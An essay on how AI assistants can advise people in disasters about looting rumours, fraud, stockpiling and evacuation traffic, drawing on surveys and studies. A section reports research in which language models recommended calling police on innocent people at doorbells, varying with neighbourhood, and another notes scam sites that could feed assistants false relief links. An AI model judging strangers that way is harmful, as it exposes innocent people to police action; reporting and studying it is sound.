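In a 2024 survey by the motoring club AAA, Floridians cited looting less often than several other reasons for not evacuating. ClickOrlando's *Many Florida residents would ignore hurricane evac warnings* (2024) reports that 19% cited looting, while more wanted to be there to repair damage (33%), thought the storm would turn away (29%), did not know where to go (24%) or could not afford to leave (23%). In the same survey, 27% said they would ignore a warning to evacuate, according to WOKV. A Harvard survey of Gulf Coast residents the year after Katrina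 showed a similar pattern. PropertyCasualty360's *One Third of Gulf Coast Residents Will Not Evacuate* (2006) reports that the most common reason for staying, given by more than 70%, was that they thought their homes would be safe, while 31% worried about theft or damage to their possessions.

Those answers were about hypothetical storms. *Natural Disaster Evacuation Modeling*, by Kuhlman, Marathe and colleagues, summarises a survey with more than 1,200 responses from counties that Hurricane Sandy hit in 2012. People who worried about crime or looting were significantly less likely to have left, while people whose neighbours left were more likely to leave too.

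Kuhlman and colleagues built both effects into a simulation of Virginia Beach. A simulated household has some chance of leaving once any of its neighbours have gone, but the chance drops to zero when too many have gone, because too few people remain to deter thieves. In one worked example, the chance is 20% and the cut-off is 40% of neighbours. Including the cut-off reduced evacuation in the simulation by as much as 50%, but nobody observed this in Virginia Beach itself. The Sandy survey found that worry about looting and the departure of neighbours have opposite effects on evacuation, but it didn't show that people stop leaving once most of the street is empty.

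The surveys all found that fear of looting keeps some people at home, but their estimates of how many differ. An assistant should ask what is stopping the user from leaving. If the user is staying because they have two dogs and no money for a hotel, arguing against looting stories would waste what may be the assistant's only message.

### Comparing the costs of each mistake

An assistant can often advise a user about reported looting without knowing whether the report is true. It can compare what would happen if the user acted on a false report with what would happen if they ignored a true one.

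With the strongest evidence in the table, a police record, the probability is 91%. If burglars enter one home in 50, take $5,000 worth of goods from each, and always avoid occupied homes, the man saves on average 0.91 × 1/50 × $5,000, or about $91, by staying. If a storm surge is coming and staying gives him a 1-in-1,000 chance of drowning, he would be accepting that risk to save $91, or less than $3 if his only evidence is the cousin's story.

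The numbers are invented, but the answer would change only if they were wrong by a very large factor, and he can take the things he most wants to keep. But on a mild night with no alert and no evacuation order, he loses nothing by staying at home, so the assistant has no reason to advise him to leave.

The best case for staying is to protect a house from fire, rather than from thieves. KQED's *In Fire-Scarred Altadena, These Residents Refused to Leave* describes how Justin Murphy drove his mother to safety during the Eaton Fire in California in January 2025, then went back. He and his brother fought the fire all night with hoses, buckets and sprinklers. They lost a garage and a study but saved the house, and probably other houses downwind. The same fire killed 19 people and destroyed more than 9,400 structures, according to Hey SoCal's *Investigation finds no fault in Eaton Fire evacuation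 decisions* (2026).

Some of the 19 may have had no chance to leave, so their deaths don't measure the risk of staying to fight. But of the people who stayed, reporters can interview only the survivors, which makes staying look safer than it is. An assistant should acknowledge that the Murphys saved their house, but add that they were two able adults with water and luck, and that it can't predict whether the user will be as lucky.

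Other decisions are less one-sided, and the user can often get most of the benefit of trusting someone without most of the risk.

| Decision | If the user trusts and is wrong | If the user refuses and is wrong | A way to limit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer a knock at night | Robbery or assault | A missed warning, lift or source of power | Speak through a closed door or window; ask for a name and house number; phone another neighbour |
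| Lend a generator | It doesn't come back, or the borrower runs it indoors | A neighbour's medical device stops | Keep the generator and charge the neighbour's battery from it |
| Take in a stranded stranger | Theft or assault | Someone freezes or collapses in the heat | Call for help; bring blankets or water outside; have a second adult there before opening the door |
| Pay a roofer who turns up | A lost deposit | Rain ruins the rooms below | Cover the hole with a tarpaulin first; check who he is before signing |

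The woman whose father needed oxygen could have asked the man at the door which house he lived in. He could then have run his generator outside, at the safe distance, and left the end of a heavy-duty cord on her step. If the father's battery had only minutes left and he had no cylinder, she should have opened the door at once, because her father was much more likely to lose his oxygen than the man was to be a burglar.

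Lending a generator can also endanger a trustworthy borrower. Someone who has never used one may put it in the kitchen, so the lender should repeat the rule about keeping it at least 20 feet from the house.

### Precautions that help either way

Some precautions are so easy that the user can take them without deciding whether to believe a story about thieves. AAA's advice for the 2026 hurricane season, in WGCU's *Nearly one in four Floridians haven't made hurricane prep for 2026* (2026), includes photographing or filming the home and its contents, checking the insurance and choosing an evacuation route. The photos or video support an insurance claim for either theft or storm damage. Locking up, swapping phone numbers with neighbours and packing documents, medicines and small valuables are also useful even if no thief comes.

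Of the 400 Floridians in AAA's survey, 44% had bought emergency supplies, but only 26% had reviewed their insurance and 14% their evacuation routes. Nearly a quarter did not know that homeowners' insurance usually excludes floods. Most flood policies have a 30-day waiting period, so an assistant should mention them when someone asks in spring about preparing for hurricanes, not first bring them up when a storm is two days away.

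Other precautions against thieves make the physical danger worse. A man who wheels his running generator into the garage at night so that nobody steals it can poison his family. He should chain it up outside, or switch it off and bring it in only once it has cooled. Furniture against the front door may delay a burglar, but it will also slow the family's escape if a candle starts a fire.

### When fear of looters leads to shooting

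On 1 September 2005, three days after Katrina, three Black men were walking to an evacuation point at the ferry landing in Algiers Point, a mostly white part of New Orleans that had not flooded. White residents had armed themselves and blocked streets, saying they were keeping looters out. One resident fired a shotgun at the three men and wounded them. He pleaded guilty to federal charges in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to ten years in prison.

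The racism in that case was much more than a misjudgment of risk, but the residents did misjudge the risk too. Looting somewhere in the city gave them almost no reason to think that these men were looters. Suppose the police confirm that one burglar is on a street, and 200 other people are walking down it looking for water, relatives or a way out. A man with a gun who stops one of these 201 people at random has a 1-in-201 chance of stopping the burglar.

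If a user asks whether to sit on the porch with a gun or join neighbours who are stopping strangers, the assistant should advise against it. The user can instead stay indoors, call the police if they see a break-in, and write down what they saw. The assistant should also warn users who plan to walk at night through a street guarded this way, or to force the door of an empty building to look for survivors. They should go with others if they can, carry a light, and call out who they are.

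### Fraud is the more common threat

A user should be much more suspicious of people who want money or personal details. *Disaster Assistance Scams*, a May 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's audit agency, has the best recent figures. In a Census Bureau survey from the summer of 2024, between 61.5% and 77.3% of adults displaced by a disaster in the past year received a possible scam offer within a month. That is about 1.9 to 2.7 million people. The survey was experimental, and the offers may not have cost anyone money. But these people received the offers themselves, whereas Quarantelli's 70% to 90% had only heard that someone was looting.

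GAO also cites a June 2025 Harris Poll in which an estimated 37% had experienced fraud after a disaster. Identity theft was the most common kind, at 14%, while 10% mentioned fraud involving charities and 8% fraud involving contractors. GAO stresses that nobody knows the true rate of fraud and that many victims never report it.

Complaints cover only a small part of the fraud that follows disasters. The Justice Department's National Center for Disaster Fraud passed on 2,167 complaints of identity theft from 2023 and 2024 for investigation, along with 120 about home repairs and 63 about charities. One complaint could count under several headings, and staff had no precise definitions for sorting them. An assistant can't conclude from these figures that dishonest roofers are rare, because people may complain about a roofer to the local police or a licensing board instead.

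In 2024 the FBI received more than 4,500 complaints about fraudulent charities, crowdfunding accounts and disaster relief campaigns, with reported losses of about $96 million, or roughly $21,000 per complaint. According to the FBI, impersonation of government officials cost victims $797.9 million in 2025, though that figure is not limited to disasters.

One of GAO's examples closely resembles the roofer who wanted $4,000 in cash. After Hurricane Ian, an unlicensed contractor in Sarasota County, Florida, signed more than 38 contracts in four months to repair or build carports, sheds and screen rooms. He took deposits of $1,500 to $15,000 and never started work. Most of the theft charges involved victims aged 65 or over. The court sentenced him to five years in prison and ordered him to repay $212,418.

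After the 2018 California wildfires, another swindler used a genuine licence number that belonged to a different contractor, so the assistant should tell the man with the hole in his roof to call the state licensing board and ask whose number it is. He should also get the price, the work and the schedule in writing, and hold back the final payment until the job is done. If the roofer says the offer ends today, that is a reason to wait. Meanwhile, a neighbour or a volunteer group may be able to help him put up a tarpaulin.

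Some fraudsters pose as officials. The State of Oklahoma's *Avoiding Post-Disaster Scams and Fraud* advises asking for a government photo ID and taking a picture of it, and says that the federal disaster agency FEMA charges nothing for applications or inspections. GAO warns that uniforms and titles are easy to fake, so the user should also look up the agency's number and call to verify the person's identity. Donors should check charities too, because fake ones often choose names close to those of well-known charities.

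Scammers can also fool assistants that search the web. GAO's *After A Disaster, Survivors May Get Hit Again By Scammers* (2026) explains that AI has helped make scams more frequent and harder to detect. Investigators in one state found copies of the state's emergency website, some with an AI-made image of the US Vice President and a donation link. An assistant looking for relief funds could give a user such a link.

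An assistant's advice on where to report fraud may also be out of date. For 20 years the standard answer was the National Center for Disaster Fraud, but it closed on 31 March 2026 (Justice Department, *Closing the National Center for Disaster Fraud*, 2026). GAO's report, published seven weeks later, still describes the centre as operating, so even a recent official source can be out of date. The Justice Department's *Disaster Fraud* page now directs victims of consumer fraud and identity theft to the Federal Trade Commission, and local cases to the police or the state attorney general. Someone who has just paid should call their bank or card company first, because the payment may still be reversible.

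### Danger inside the home or shelter

Most advice about looters is based on the assumption that the danger is outside the home. For someone with a violent partner, "stay in and lock the door" can be the worst answer, and telling them that people pull together in a crisis is no better. Most studies that measured partner violence after disasters found that it rose.

If a user says she is afraid of someone she lives with, the assistant should ask whether it is safe to keep writing, because he may read her phone. If she is in immediate danger, it should tell her to call the emergency number or get to other people. Otherwise it can help her choose somewhere to go and a neighbour who will call the police if she gives a signal. At a shelter, she can ask to speak to a staff member alone, tell them his name, and ask for a bed away from him. The assistant should not suggest that they evacuate together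 to save petrol.

### How models judge strangers

An assistant could follow all of this advice and still misjudge people because of what it learned in training. Strangers at the door come up more than anyone else in this evidence, and Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024), in *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, tested how models react to them. They used 928 videos from Amazon Ring doorbell cameras in and around Los Angeles, San Francisco and New York. Paid annotators had labelled what happened in each video, and 39.4% showed a theft or an attempted break-in. GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 and Claude 3 Sonnet each saw up to ten frames per video and answered two questions, whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. The researchers asked each question three times.

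When the video showed no crime, GPT-4 recommended calling the police in 11.9% of its answers, Gemini in 38.5% and Claude in 43.0%. GPT-4's figure excludes its refusals, which made up about four-fifths of its responses to the police question. The models rarely identified a crime, and Gemini never did, so they often recommended calling the police without having identified one.

The models' answers also varied with the neighbourhood, although the question did not mention it. When there was a crime, Gemini recommended calling the police in 64.7% of its answers for mostly white neighbourhoods and 51.8% for the others. But after adjusting for the activity, the time of day and other factors, both GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to recommend calling the police as the white share of the population rose. These results show that the advice varied with something other than what the person did, though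 they don't amount to one simple bias. A darker skin tone did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police.

In neighbourhoods without a white majority, Claude recommended calling the police in 45.4% of its answers when there was a crime and 45.1% when there was none. The likelihood ratio is 1.01, so its advice was even weaker evidence of a crime than the cousin's rumour. After the same adjustment, all three models were also 33 to 48 percentage points more likely to recommend calling the police at night.

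The study did not compare the models with people, and its question described "an unfamiliar person near someone's home", which may have suggested a threat. The models date from late 2023 and early 2024, and developers have replaced them several times since. Their error rates don't describe current assistants, but the test is still worth running on newer models, with matched scenarios in which only the neighbourhood changes.

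Models can also be too optimistic about people. Bian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, had eight models from the GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families play characters in a chatroom, then compared their chats with human ones. The characters were more polite and positive than the humans, and they repeated each other more. Bian and colleagues call this pattern "Utopian" and attribute it partly to the data developers use to teach models which answers people prefer, because that data favours cheerful replies.

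The simulated population also had an unrealistic mix of jobs. Professionals are 10.4% of the world's workers but made up between 26.6% and 62.2% of the characters, depending on the model. Farm workers and labourers in basic jobs are 40.2% of the world's workers but were at most 6.4% of the characters. If a shelter manager asked such a model to imagine her first night, it might describe a building full of polite professionals and leave out people who had lost a day's wages to get there.

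This study examined chatroom talk, not behaviour in disasters, so it doesn't show that a model will trust a dishonest roofer. Together with Jain and colleagues' results, though, it suggests that a model could overestimate the danger from a stranger at the door and also overestimate how well an imagined crowd would behave. Making the model more trusting in general would reduce the first error but worsen the second.

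### "Should I stay to protect my house?"

Suppose a man on the Florida coast asks this at 4 p.m., with a hurricane due overnight. He has seen posts about looting in the next town. The assistant has his address and can read the county's evacuation orders and the current alerts. Its answer should start with the order, since that decides the matter whether or not the posts are true. It shouldn't mock his worry or promise that nobody will break in. It should give him something to do about the house, and then ask about the other things that commonly keep people from leaving. If there were no order or alert and his home was safe, it could tell him to stay and lock up as usual. Here it could reply:

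> No, leave now. At 4:02 p.m. your address was under an evacuation order and a storm surge warning. Water could cover your road tonight, and rescuers may not be able to reach you. I found no police report of a break-in near you. There may still have been one, but stories about looting spread in almost every disaster, and nothing in the house is worth risking your life for. Take ten minutes in total to film each room, lock up, and pack your medicines, documents and anything small you couldn't replace. Tell a neighbour where you're going, and ask if they need a lift. If you hear later that someone has broken in, call the police and don't go back until officials reopen the area. Do you have a car, somewhere to stay, and room for any pets?

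## Stockpiling and evacuation when millions get the same advice

One household that buys an extra case of water or leaves town a few hours early barely affects anyone else. But an AI assistant may give the same advice to much of a city on the same evening, and the people who follow it can empty the shops or block the road. In November 2026 a rumour gave many Americans a reason to ask whether they should stock up.

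### The 90-day blackout rumour

TikTok videos warned that the whole United States would lose power for 90 days starting on 17 November, and urged viewers to store food, water and medicine. *National outages, emergency alerts become fodder for doomsday conspiracy theories* (Watford, 2026) lists the events that such posts treated as warning signs. Officials or companies had an ordinary explanation for each.

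| Date | Event | Explanation given |
|---|---|---|
| 12–14 November | Microsoft's email and other services failed | A technical problem |
| 13 November | The aviation regulator halted all departures for more than four hours | A contractor's work on a router in Arkansas |
| 16 November | Customers of several large banks had trouble using their accounts | A separate technical problem |
| 17 November | Apple services and the National Security Agency's internal network failed | Separate technical problems |
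| 17 November | An emergency alert test interrupted television and radio | A routine test, announced in September and required at least every three years |

The number 90 may have come from a Defense Department programme, cited in some posts, to let military bases run for at least 90 days without the civilian grid. One video appeared to show President Trump announcing the blackout. PolitiFact found the original video, from a news conference on 9 November, in which he did not announce a blackout. The account that posted the altered version was urging people to buy cryptocurrency before the power went out, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

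FEMA, the federal disaster agency, wrote on Facebook that there was "no secret emergency happening here", and federal officials said they had no evidence that the outages were connected. Some of the outages may still have had similar causes. *The Public Is Prepping for Disaster* (Wilkins, 2026) links to an article whose headline says the banks and the National Security Agency had blamed AI.

The rumour was false, but the power grid does have weaknesses. The American Society of Civil Engineers gave the country's energy infrastructure a D+ in 2025. In October 2026 the federal cybersecurity agency called for immediate repairs to critical flaws in PHP, software that runs nearly 70% of websites, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Britain and the Pentagon told people to get ready in October*. Nine days after the blackout's rumoured start date, Thanksgiving storms left more than 400,000 without power,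 according to TMZ's *Thanksgiving Blackouts Leave More Than 400,000 Without Power, Millions at Risk* (2026). New Jersey had declared a state of emergency the evening before, and forecasters had named 20 states at risk of outages (Skinner 2026, *Map shows states at risk of Thanksgiving power outages*). People who had stored water because of a fake video may have needed it during these storms.

Anyone who asked an assistant about supplies that month could have received two official answers that seem to conflict. Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin said Americans did not need to stockpile for widespread disruptions to power, water and food (PBS News 2026, *Debunking social media posts that claim a 90-day blackout will start*). Yet FEMA recommends that every household keep three days of supplies at all times. Britain had also begun a campaign in October telling households to be self-sufficient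 for three days (The National 2026, *UK government advises stockpiling water and food*). Sweden recommends a week, and Germany ten days if possible. James Kendra of the Disaster Research Center thought "three days is not enough" (Skinner 2026, *Doomsday Readiness*).

These statements are compatible. People had no good reason to expect a national blackout that Tuesday, but they always have good reason to be able to manage for several days without shops or power. An assistant that repeated only Mullin's statement would have given people less guidance than FEMA ordinarily does.

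Kendra's co-director, Tricia Wachtendorf, told Skinner that "widespread panic" is a myth and that it is harder to get people to take precautions at all. She said it was good if the rumour started them thinking about precautions. New York City's emergency agency used the attention this way, posting that there was a lot of talk about emergencies and asking residents to make a plan, gather supplies and stay informed (Skinner 2026, *Major Cities Update Emergency Advice as Mass Outages, Weather Events Hit US*).

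### How sensible purchases empty a shop

Imagine a town of 10,000 households that each buy one pack of bottled water a week. The shops start every week with 12,000 packs, so they have 2,000 to spare. If a share *s* of the households buys one extra pack in the same week, total demand is

10,000 × (1 + *s*),

which exceeds 12,000 as soon as *s* is more than 20%. If half the town does it, demand is 15,000 and the shops are 3,000 packs short. Nobody has bought more than two packs. Some of the people who go home with nothing only wanted their usual one.

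If all 10,000 households buy the extra pack but spread the purchases evenly over eight weeks, weekly demand rises by 1,250 packs to 11,250 and the shelves never empty. The town ends up with 10,000 extra packs at home, twice as many as if half the households had each bought one at once and the shops had had enough. Spreading the purchases over five weeks would also just work, but it would leave no spare stock if a lorry came late.

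Products that people rarely buy run out much sooner. If the same town's shops hold 50 generators, one household in 200 can buy them all. By 15 November, 21 of the 26 high-priced generators on Costco's website had sold out, according to Lichtenberg. Costco's total sales rose much less sharply. Its American sales, excluding fuel, grew by 8.1% in the four weeks to 1 November, the same pace as earlier in its financial year. Analysts at Mizuho Securities estimated growth of 11% to 12% from the last week of October into early November, though some of that growth may have come from holiday shopping.

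The buying began before the outages. Inland News Today's *Costco shoppers panic-buy water, generators after freak outages* (2026) reports that Costco's finance chief dated it to the end of October and linked it to "a variety of concerns on social media". Lichtenberg notes that it also followed the British campaign and several other official warnings. The timing fits either explanation, and the social media concerns and official warnings could easily have reinforced each other.

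### Who emptied the shelves in 2020

In the weeks before Britain's first Covid lockdown began on 23 March 2020, newspapers blamed shortages on greedy shoppers. *Preparing for a pandemic* (O'Connell, de Paula and Smith, 2021) checked this against the purchases of 17,093 British households that scanned the barcode of everything they brought home. Spending on staples such as pasta, rice and tins peaked on 14 March at more than 80% above the same day in 2019.

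Out of 138 types of product, 30 rose by more than 25% over the four weeks. Purchases of soap more than doubled, and purchases of dried pasta rose by 49%. To find out why, O'Connell and colleagues wrote the average quantity bought as *Q* = *E* × *C*, where *E* is how often households bought the product and *C* is how much they bought each time. The change from 2019 to 2020 then splits into three parts:

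Δ*Q* = *C*₂₀₁₉ Δ*E* + *E*₂₀₁₉ Δ*C* + Δ*E* Δ*C*

An increase in household purchases can be split into three parts, which come from buying more often, buying more at a time, and the two combined. Suppose households used to buy pasta on 10% of days, two packs at a time, and now buy it on 14% of days, 2.1 packs at a time. Average daily purchases rise from 0.2 to 0.294 packs. Buying more often accounts for 0.08 of that 0.094 increase, or 85%.

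In the real data, it accounted for an average of 70% of the increase across the 30 products. Most of this came from households that would not normally have bought the product in those weeks, rather than from households that bought it repeatedly. People made hardly any extra shopping trips, but they were more likely to buy a bag of rice when they were in the shop.

O'Connell and colleagues calculated that a limit of two packs per purchase for the whole four weeks would have reduced the average increase only from 44% to 34%, even if nobody got around it by switching brands or coming back the next day. The supermarkets brought in limits when demand was already returning to normal.

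Richer households stocked up more, with purchases of the 30 products rising by 54% in the highest social group and 33% in the lowest. The data cover only what people managed to buy, so part of this gap could reflect poorer shoppers finding empty shelves. O'Connell and colleagues cite similar findings that hoarding after Japan's 2011 earthquake came mainly from a larger share of people buying, and that hoarding during the 2008 rice crisis was more common among the rich.

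*Is it really "panic buying"?* (Ntontis, Vestergren and colleagues, 2022) cites a report that about 3% of shoppers bought excessive quantities of pasta. But the typical buyer took one extra packet and wouldn't consider herself greedy, so an assistant that tells users not to be greedy will miss most of the problem.

### Buying because others will buy

Ntontis and colleagues interviewed 23 people in Britain about their shopping at the start of the pandemic. One said that people who didn't need eggs bought them because they thought everyone else was about to, and "then it becomes true". Another believed the government's statement that there was enough food, but worried about whether she could get any once other people started stockpiling. A third did a normal Saturday shop, saw a Facebook message around lunchtime saying the same supermarket's shelves were empty, and began buying two of things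 instead of one.

The interviewees often used the word "panic", mostly about other people, but they described fear, empty shelves or ordinary preparation. Ntontis and colleagues want researchers to drop the term "panic buying", partly because it can encourage the behaviour it describes. Clifford Stott, a co-author, had told Fortune (2021) that pictures of frantic, selfish shoppers are misleading. The sample was small and recruited partly through friends, and people may play down how much they bought. The interviews are good evidence of how shoppers explained their buying, but weaker evidence of how much each motive mattered.

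The town of 10,000 households shows how such expectations can be self-fulfilling. Suppose each household buys an extra pack only if it expects the shelves to empty. If they all expect fewer than 2,000 others to buy extra, none of them does, and the shelves stay stocked. If they all expect 3,000 others to buy extra, all 10,000 do, and demand reaches 20,000 packs of water against a stock of 12,000. In both cases the stock is the same, and every household turns out to have been right to act as it did.

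How an assistant describes other people therefore matters here too. Ntontis and colleagues cite a study of Britain and Ireland in which people who mistrusted others were more likely to stockpile, as were people with higher incomes and those with children at home. If an assistant tells users that the public will empty the shops, it gives them a reason to buy before everyone else does. Assuming goodwill doesn't solve the problem either, because considerate people can also empty a shop.

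### Giving a shared signal too much weight

The economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin analysed a related problem in *Social Value of Public Information* (2002). In their model, each person must judge something uncertain, such as how soon the shops will run short. She has a private signal, such as what she saw on the shelves that morning, and a public signal that everybody receives, such as an announcement. She wants her action to fit the facts and to be close to what others do.

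Call the precision of the public signal α and that of the private signal β, where precision is one divided by the variance of the signal's errors. Someone who cared only about the facts would give the public signal a weight of

α / (α + β).

Let *r*, a number between 0 and 1, measure how much she cares about matching others. In equilibrium, when everyone is responding as well as possible to everyone else, the weight becomes

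α / (α + (1 − *r*)β),

which is larger. If the two signals are equally precise and *r* is 0.5, the weight on the public signal rises from one half to two thirds. At *r* = 0.75 it is four fifths. The public signal has this extra pull because it also helps her predict what other people will do. The drawback is that errors in private signals tend to cancel out across a population, whereas an error in the public signal moves everybody in the same direction.

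Morris and Shin showed that making a public signal somewhat more precise can leave people worse off on average, because it draws them away from good private information. Lars Svensson pointed out in 2006 that this can happen only if the public signal is less than one eighth as precise as the private one, so it is a weak argument for silence. A weather agency knows far more about a hurricane than a resident looking out of the window, so people have good reason to rely on its warnings. For shop stocks, private information may be the more precise. A woman standing in front of a full shelf knows more about that shelf than an assistant that has just read a national news story about shortages, and the assistant should tell her to go by what she can see.

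The model also assumes that everyone knows which signal is public. A conversation with an AI assistant looks private because it uses the person's own details and nothing on the screen shows that 40,000 neighbours may have received the same recommendation. Users who mistake the recommendation for personal advice will not allow for all the other people about to act on it.

### The objection that people end up unprepared

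Assistants' advice to prevent empty shelves may discourage people from buying things they need. This is a serious objection, and it is correct about a blanket "don't stockpile." Wachtendorf's point that people are slow to take precautions suggests that too little preparation is usually the larger danger. Fewer than half of the Floridians in AAA's survey, for example, had bought emergency supplies. Someone who took "no need to stockpile" literally on 17 November could have been without power and water on Thanksgiving.

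Early buying also prevents later shortages, so discouraging people from buying in a quiet month makes the next rush worse. If 85% of the town's households already have a spare pack when a storm appears in the forecast, only 15% need to buy one quickly, and demand that week is 11,500 packs. If nobody has one, the shops will be empty by the middle of the week.

If households buy supplies gradually, an emergency may come before they finish, such as in the second week of an eight-week plan. They should therefore start with whatever would be most dangerous to lack, usually water and essential medicine. A family can store much of the water it needs by filling clean, food-safe containers from the tap, which takes ten minutes, costs almost nothing and doesn't reduce the supply in shops.

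Robin Cox, a professor at Royal Roads University in Canada, told Skinner that an emergency plan, a contact list and copies of bank details may be all that some families can afford, and that this is still better than nothing. A family with $10 to spare each week can only buy supplies gradually.

### Comparing possible replies

The table shows results for the same town, with 10,000 households and 12,000 packs, assuming that half of the households ask an assistant and follow its advice, and that 30% of those have no spare water at home.

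| Reply | Packs wanted in the first week | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Buy an extra pack today | 15,000 | The shops are 3,000 packs short |
| The same, with a limit of two packs per customer | 15,000 | The limit makes no difference, because nobody wanted more than two |
| Don't buy anything extra | 10,000 | The shops cope, but 1,500 of the households that asked still have no reserve |
| Buy an extra pack today only if you have none spare | 11,500 | The shops cope, and every household that asked has a reserve |
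| Buy an extra pack in a week drawn at random from the next eight | 10,625 | The shops cope, but some households with no reserve wait for weeks |

The fourth reply does best here. It would fail if more than 40% of the households that asked had nothing spare. The assistant would then have to stagger those households too, starting with those that have babies or sick people at home.

Shops can't easily limit customers to what they need, because cashiers don't know how many people a customer is buying for or how much water they already have. An assistant can ask. FEMA recommends a gallon per person per day, so four people need 12 gallons for three days. If they already have eight, they should buy four. O'Connell and colleagues suggest that shops time their special hours for elderly and vulnerable customers to coincide with deliveries. A marketing researcher quoted in Rotman School of Management's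 *Why rational shoppers might hoard supplies* thinks that a second wave of panic buying depends on how well stores prepare and manage customers' expectations.

Waiting to stock up is often less risky than it feels. *Reducing Panic Buying During Crisis Lockdowns* cites research on 54 countries in which lockdown announcements set off bursts of buying that typically lasted seven to ten days. A household with two weeks of food can usually wait that out. That may not be true if a storm has closed the roads that delivery lorries use.

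The assistant should also explain why it suggests waiting. The user carries the risk if the shelf is empty next week, so she is entitled to know that the advice is partly for other people's benefit. "There's plenty, don't panic" would not have reassured the woman who believed in the supply but doubted the other shoppers, and the assistant usually can't see the stock anyway. Any mention of shortages may set off the expectation the assistant is trying to calm, so it probably helps to give the reason briefly, after the practical steps. Some people consider other shoppers without being asked. One of Ntontis and colleagues' interviewees bought 5% to 10% more than usual and deliberately left enough for others to do the same. O'Connell and colleagues doubt that appeals to "behave responsibly" achieve much, but those appeals were aimed at hoarders, whereas the assistant would be asking ordinary shoppers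 to choose a different week.

Suppose that on the evening of 16 November a mother of two writes, "Everyone says the power goes off tomorrow for 90 days. There are four of us. Should I go to Costco tonight?" The assistant could reply:

> You don't need to go tonight unless you're about to run out of something essential, like medicine or baby formula. At 7:10 p.m. I found no announcement of a blackout from FEMA or your electricity company, and tomorrow's alert on TV and radio is a test that FEMA scheduled in September. I can't promise that the power will stay on, so it's still worth preparing. Four people need 12 gallons of water for three days, and you can fill clean, food-safe containers from the tap this evening. You could add a few tins to your normal shop each week until you have at least three days of food, or ideally a week's worth if you can afford it. Buying gradually also leaves enough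 for people who have nothing at home. What do you already have?

### Hurricane Rita and the roads out of Houston

Roads also have limited capacity, and people can't stockpile road space. In September 2005, less than four weeks after Katrina, Hurricane Rita headed for the Texas coast as one of the strongest storms on record in the Gulf of Mexico. Officials ordered people in low-lying areas around Houston and Galveston to leave. At least 2.5 million people set off, many from outside the evacuation zones.

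Traffic stood still for hours in intense heat. Some families spent a whole day on a journey that normally takes four hours, and cars ran out of fuel on the motorway. A bus carrying nursing home residents caught fire near Dallas, and 23 of them died. Counts of deaths connected with the evacuation range from several dozen to more than 100. The hurricane turned east before landfall, and its wind and water directly killed seven people.

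Researchers call it a shadow evacuation when people outside the danger zone leave. It can happen without panic. Those families had just watched New Orleans flood on television, and the forecast still included Houston. Kuhlman and colleagues found after Hurricane Sandy that people are also more likely to leave when their neighbours do. Each decision was understandable, but together they left people from the coast stuck in traffic behind people who could have stayed at home.

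An invented example shows how much difference the advice can make. A coastal district has 12,000 cars and two roads out, and the sea will cut both roads in five hours. The highway carries 2,000 cars an hour, and the smaller road carries 1,000.

| Who leaves, and how | Time to clear the district | Cars still waiting after five hours |
|---|---|---|
| The district only, 8,000 cars by the highway and 4,000 by the smaller road | 4 hours | 0 |
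| The district only, all by the highway | 6 hours | 2,000 |
| 6,000 cars from outside the zone join in, two thirds of all the cars by the highway | 6 hours | 3,000 |
| 6,000 cars from outside join in, all by the highway | 9 hours | 8,000 |

An assistant that names the fastest road creates the second case, since the highway is faster only until everyone takes it. Checking live traffic helps only partly, because if the assistant sees a jam on the highway and sends the next 5,000 drivers down the smaller road, the jam moves there. Unlike the people in Morris and Shin's model, a driver wants to avoid doing what everyone else does. If she knew that the whole district had received the same route, she would have a reason to consider the other one.

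The assistant should give the route that officials have assigned to the user's zone, because officials can count cars, close junctions and open extra lanes. If there is no assigned route, it should name every road that is open and safe, with its approximate capacity. A navigation service with good live data could split its users between the roads in proportion to capacity. In the first case, drivers sent to the smaller road lose nothing, because both queues clear after four hours. The service should still tell users that it is dividing the traffic, because a driver who learns that it sent her and her sister different ways without explanation may ignore it next time.

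For people outside the evacuation zone, the assistant should first ask whether their home is safe to stay in. A mobile home may not survive wind that a brick house would. Someone who depends on an oxygen concentrator may be right to leave even if their street is dry, because the power could be off for days. If neither applies, the assistant can say, "Your address isn't in the evacuation zone and your house sounds solid, so it makes sense to stay. That keeps the road clear for people who could drown. The zone may change, so it's worth checking again at 9 p.m." If the user is determined to go, it is best to leave well before the rush or after the traffic has cleared, if the forecast allows.

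This reasoning never applies to someone officials have told to leave. The man on the Florida coast is under an evacuation order and a surge warning, so he should not wait for lighter traffic out of consideration for other drivers.

### What an assistant can't see

In a single conversation, an assistant can't tell how many other people have asked the same question, what answers they got, or how many acted on them. It also can't tell whether a competing assistant is sending people to the same shop. Its developer could count how often it gave similar answers in one county, but the count wouldn't show who bought water or who was already on the road.

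Extra demand could plausibly fall anywhere in a wide range, and an assistant can't tell where. Among American adults, 1% turn to a chatbot first for breaking news. If only that share of households did so in a disaster and each bought an extra pack, the town would need 100 more packs, a twentieth of its spare stock. Six in ten adults say they read AI summaries above search results. If that share of households each bought an extra pack, the town would need 6,000 more, three times its spare stock.

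An assistant can still prefer advice that works whether few or many households follow it. "Buy what you lack for three days, and add the rest gradually" does no harm if 100 households follow it, and if 6,000 do, it does far less harm than "stock up today". Developers could also have the assistant suggest a random shopping week to each user, which doesn't require knowing anything about other users. With 6,000 households spread over eight weeks, the town would need only about 750 extra packs a week.

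## Advice to officials on warnings, policing and disorder

An official who believes a false story about looters can do more harm than a resident who believes it, who may stay home to guard his house. The official can pull police off rescue work across a whole city, or hold back a flood warning from everyone who lives by the river. If the official asks an AI assistant for help with such a decision, an assistant with the same mistaken view of the public will make it easier to act on that view.

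### Three links between officials and panic

People who talk about panic in a disaster nearly always mean panic by the general public. In *Elites and Panic*, Clarke and Chess (2008) proposed that elites, meaning officials and other powerful people, may fear public panic, cause panic, or panic themselves. They used many examples, including their own research on the 2001 anthrax attacks, but called the argument "evocative, not definitive".

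Fear of public panic can lead officials to keep quiet. During the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the utility's representatives did not tell residents or even government officials how serious the situation was. They were trying to "ease the level of panic and concern", according to Clarke's earlier essay. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami may be a much deadlier case. A note added 11 days later to *Fear of Fear*, a column on crisis communication, says that officials and experts who knew the wave might be coming decided not to warn the public because they feared causing panic. That is an early account, and some of these officials and experts may also have had no quick way to reach people on the beaches.

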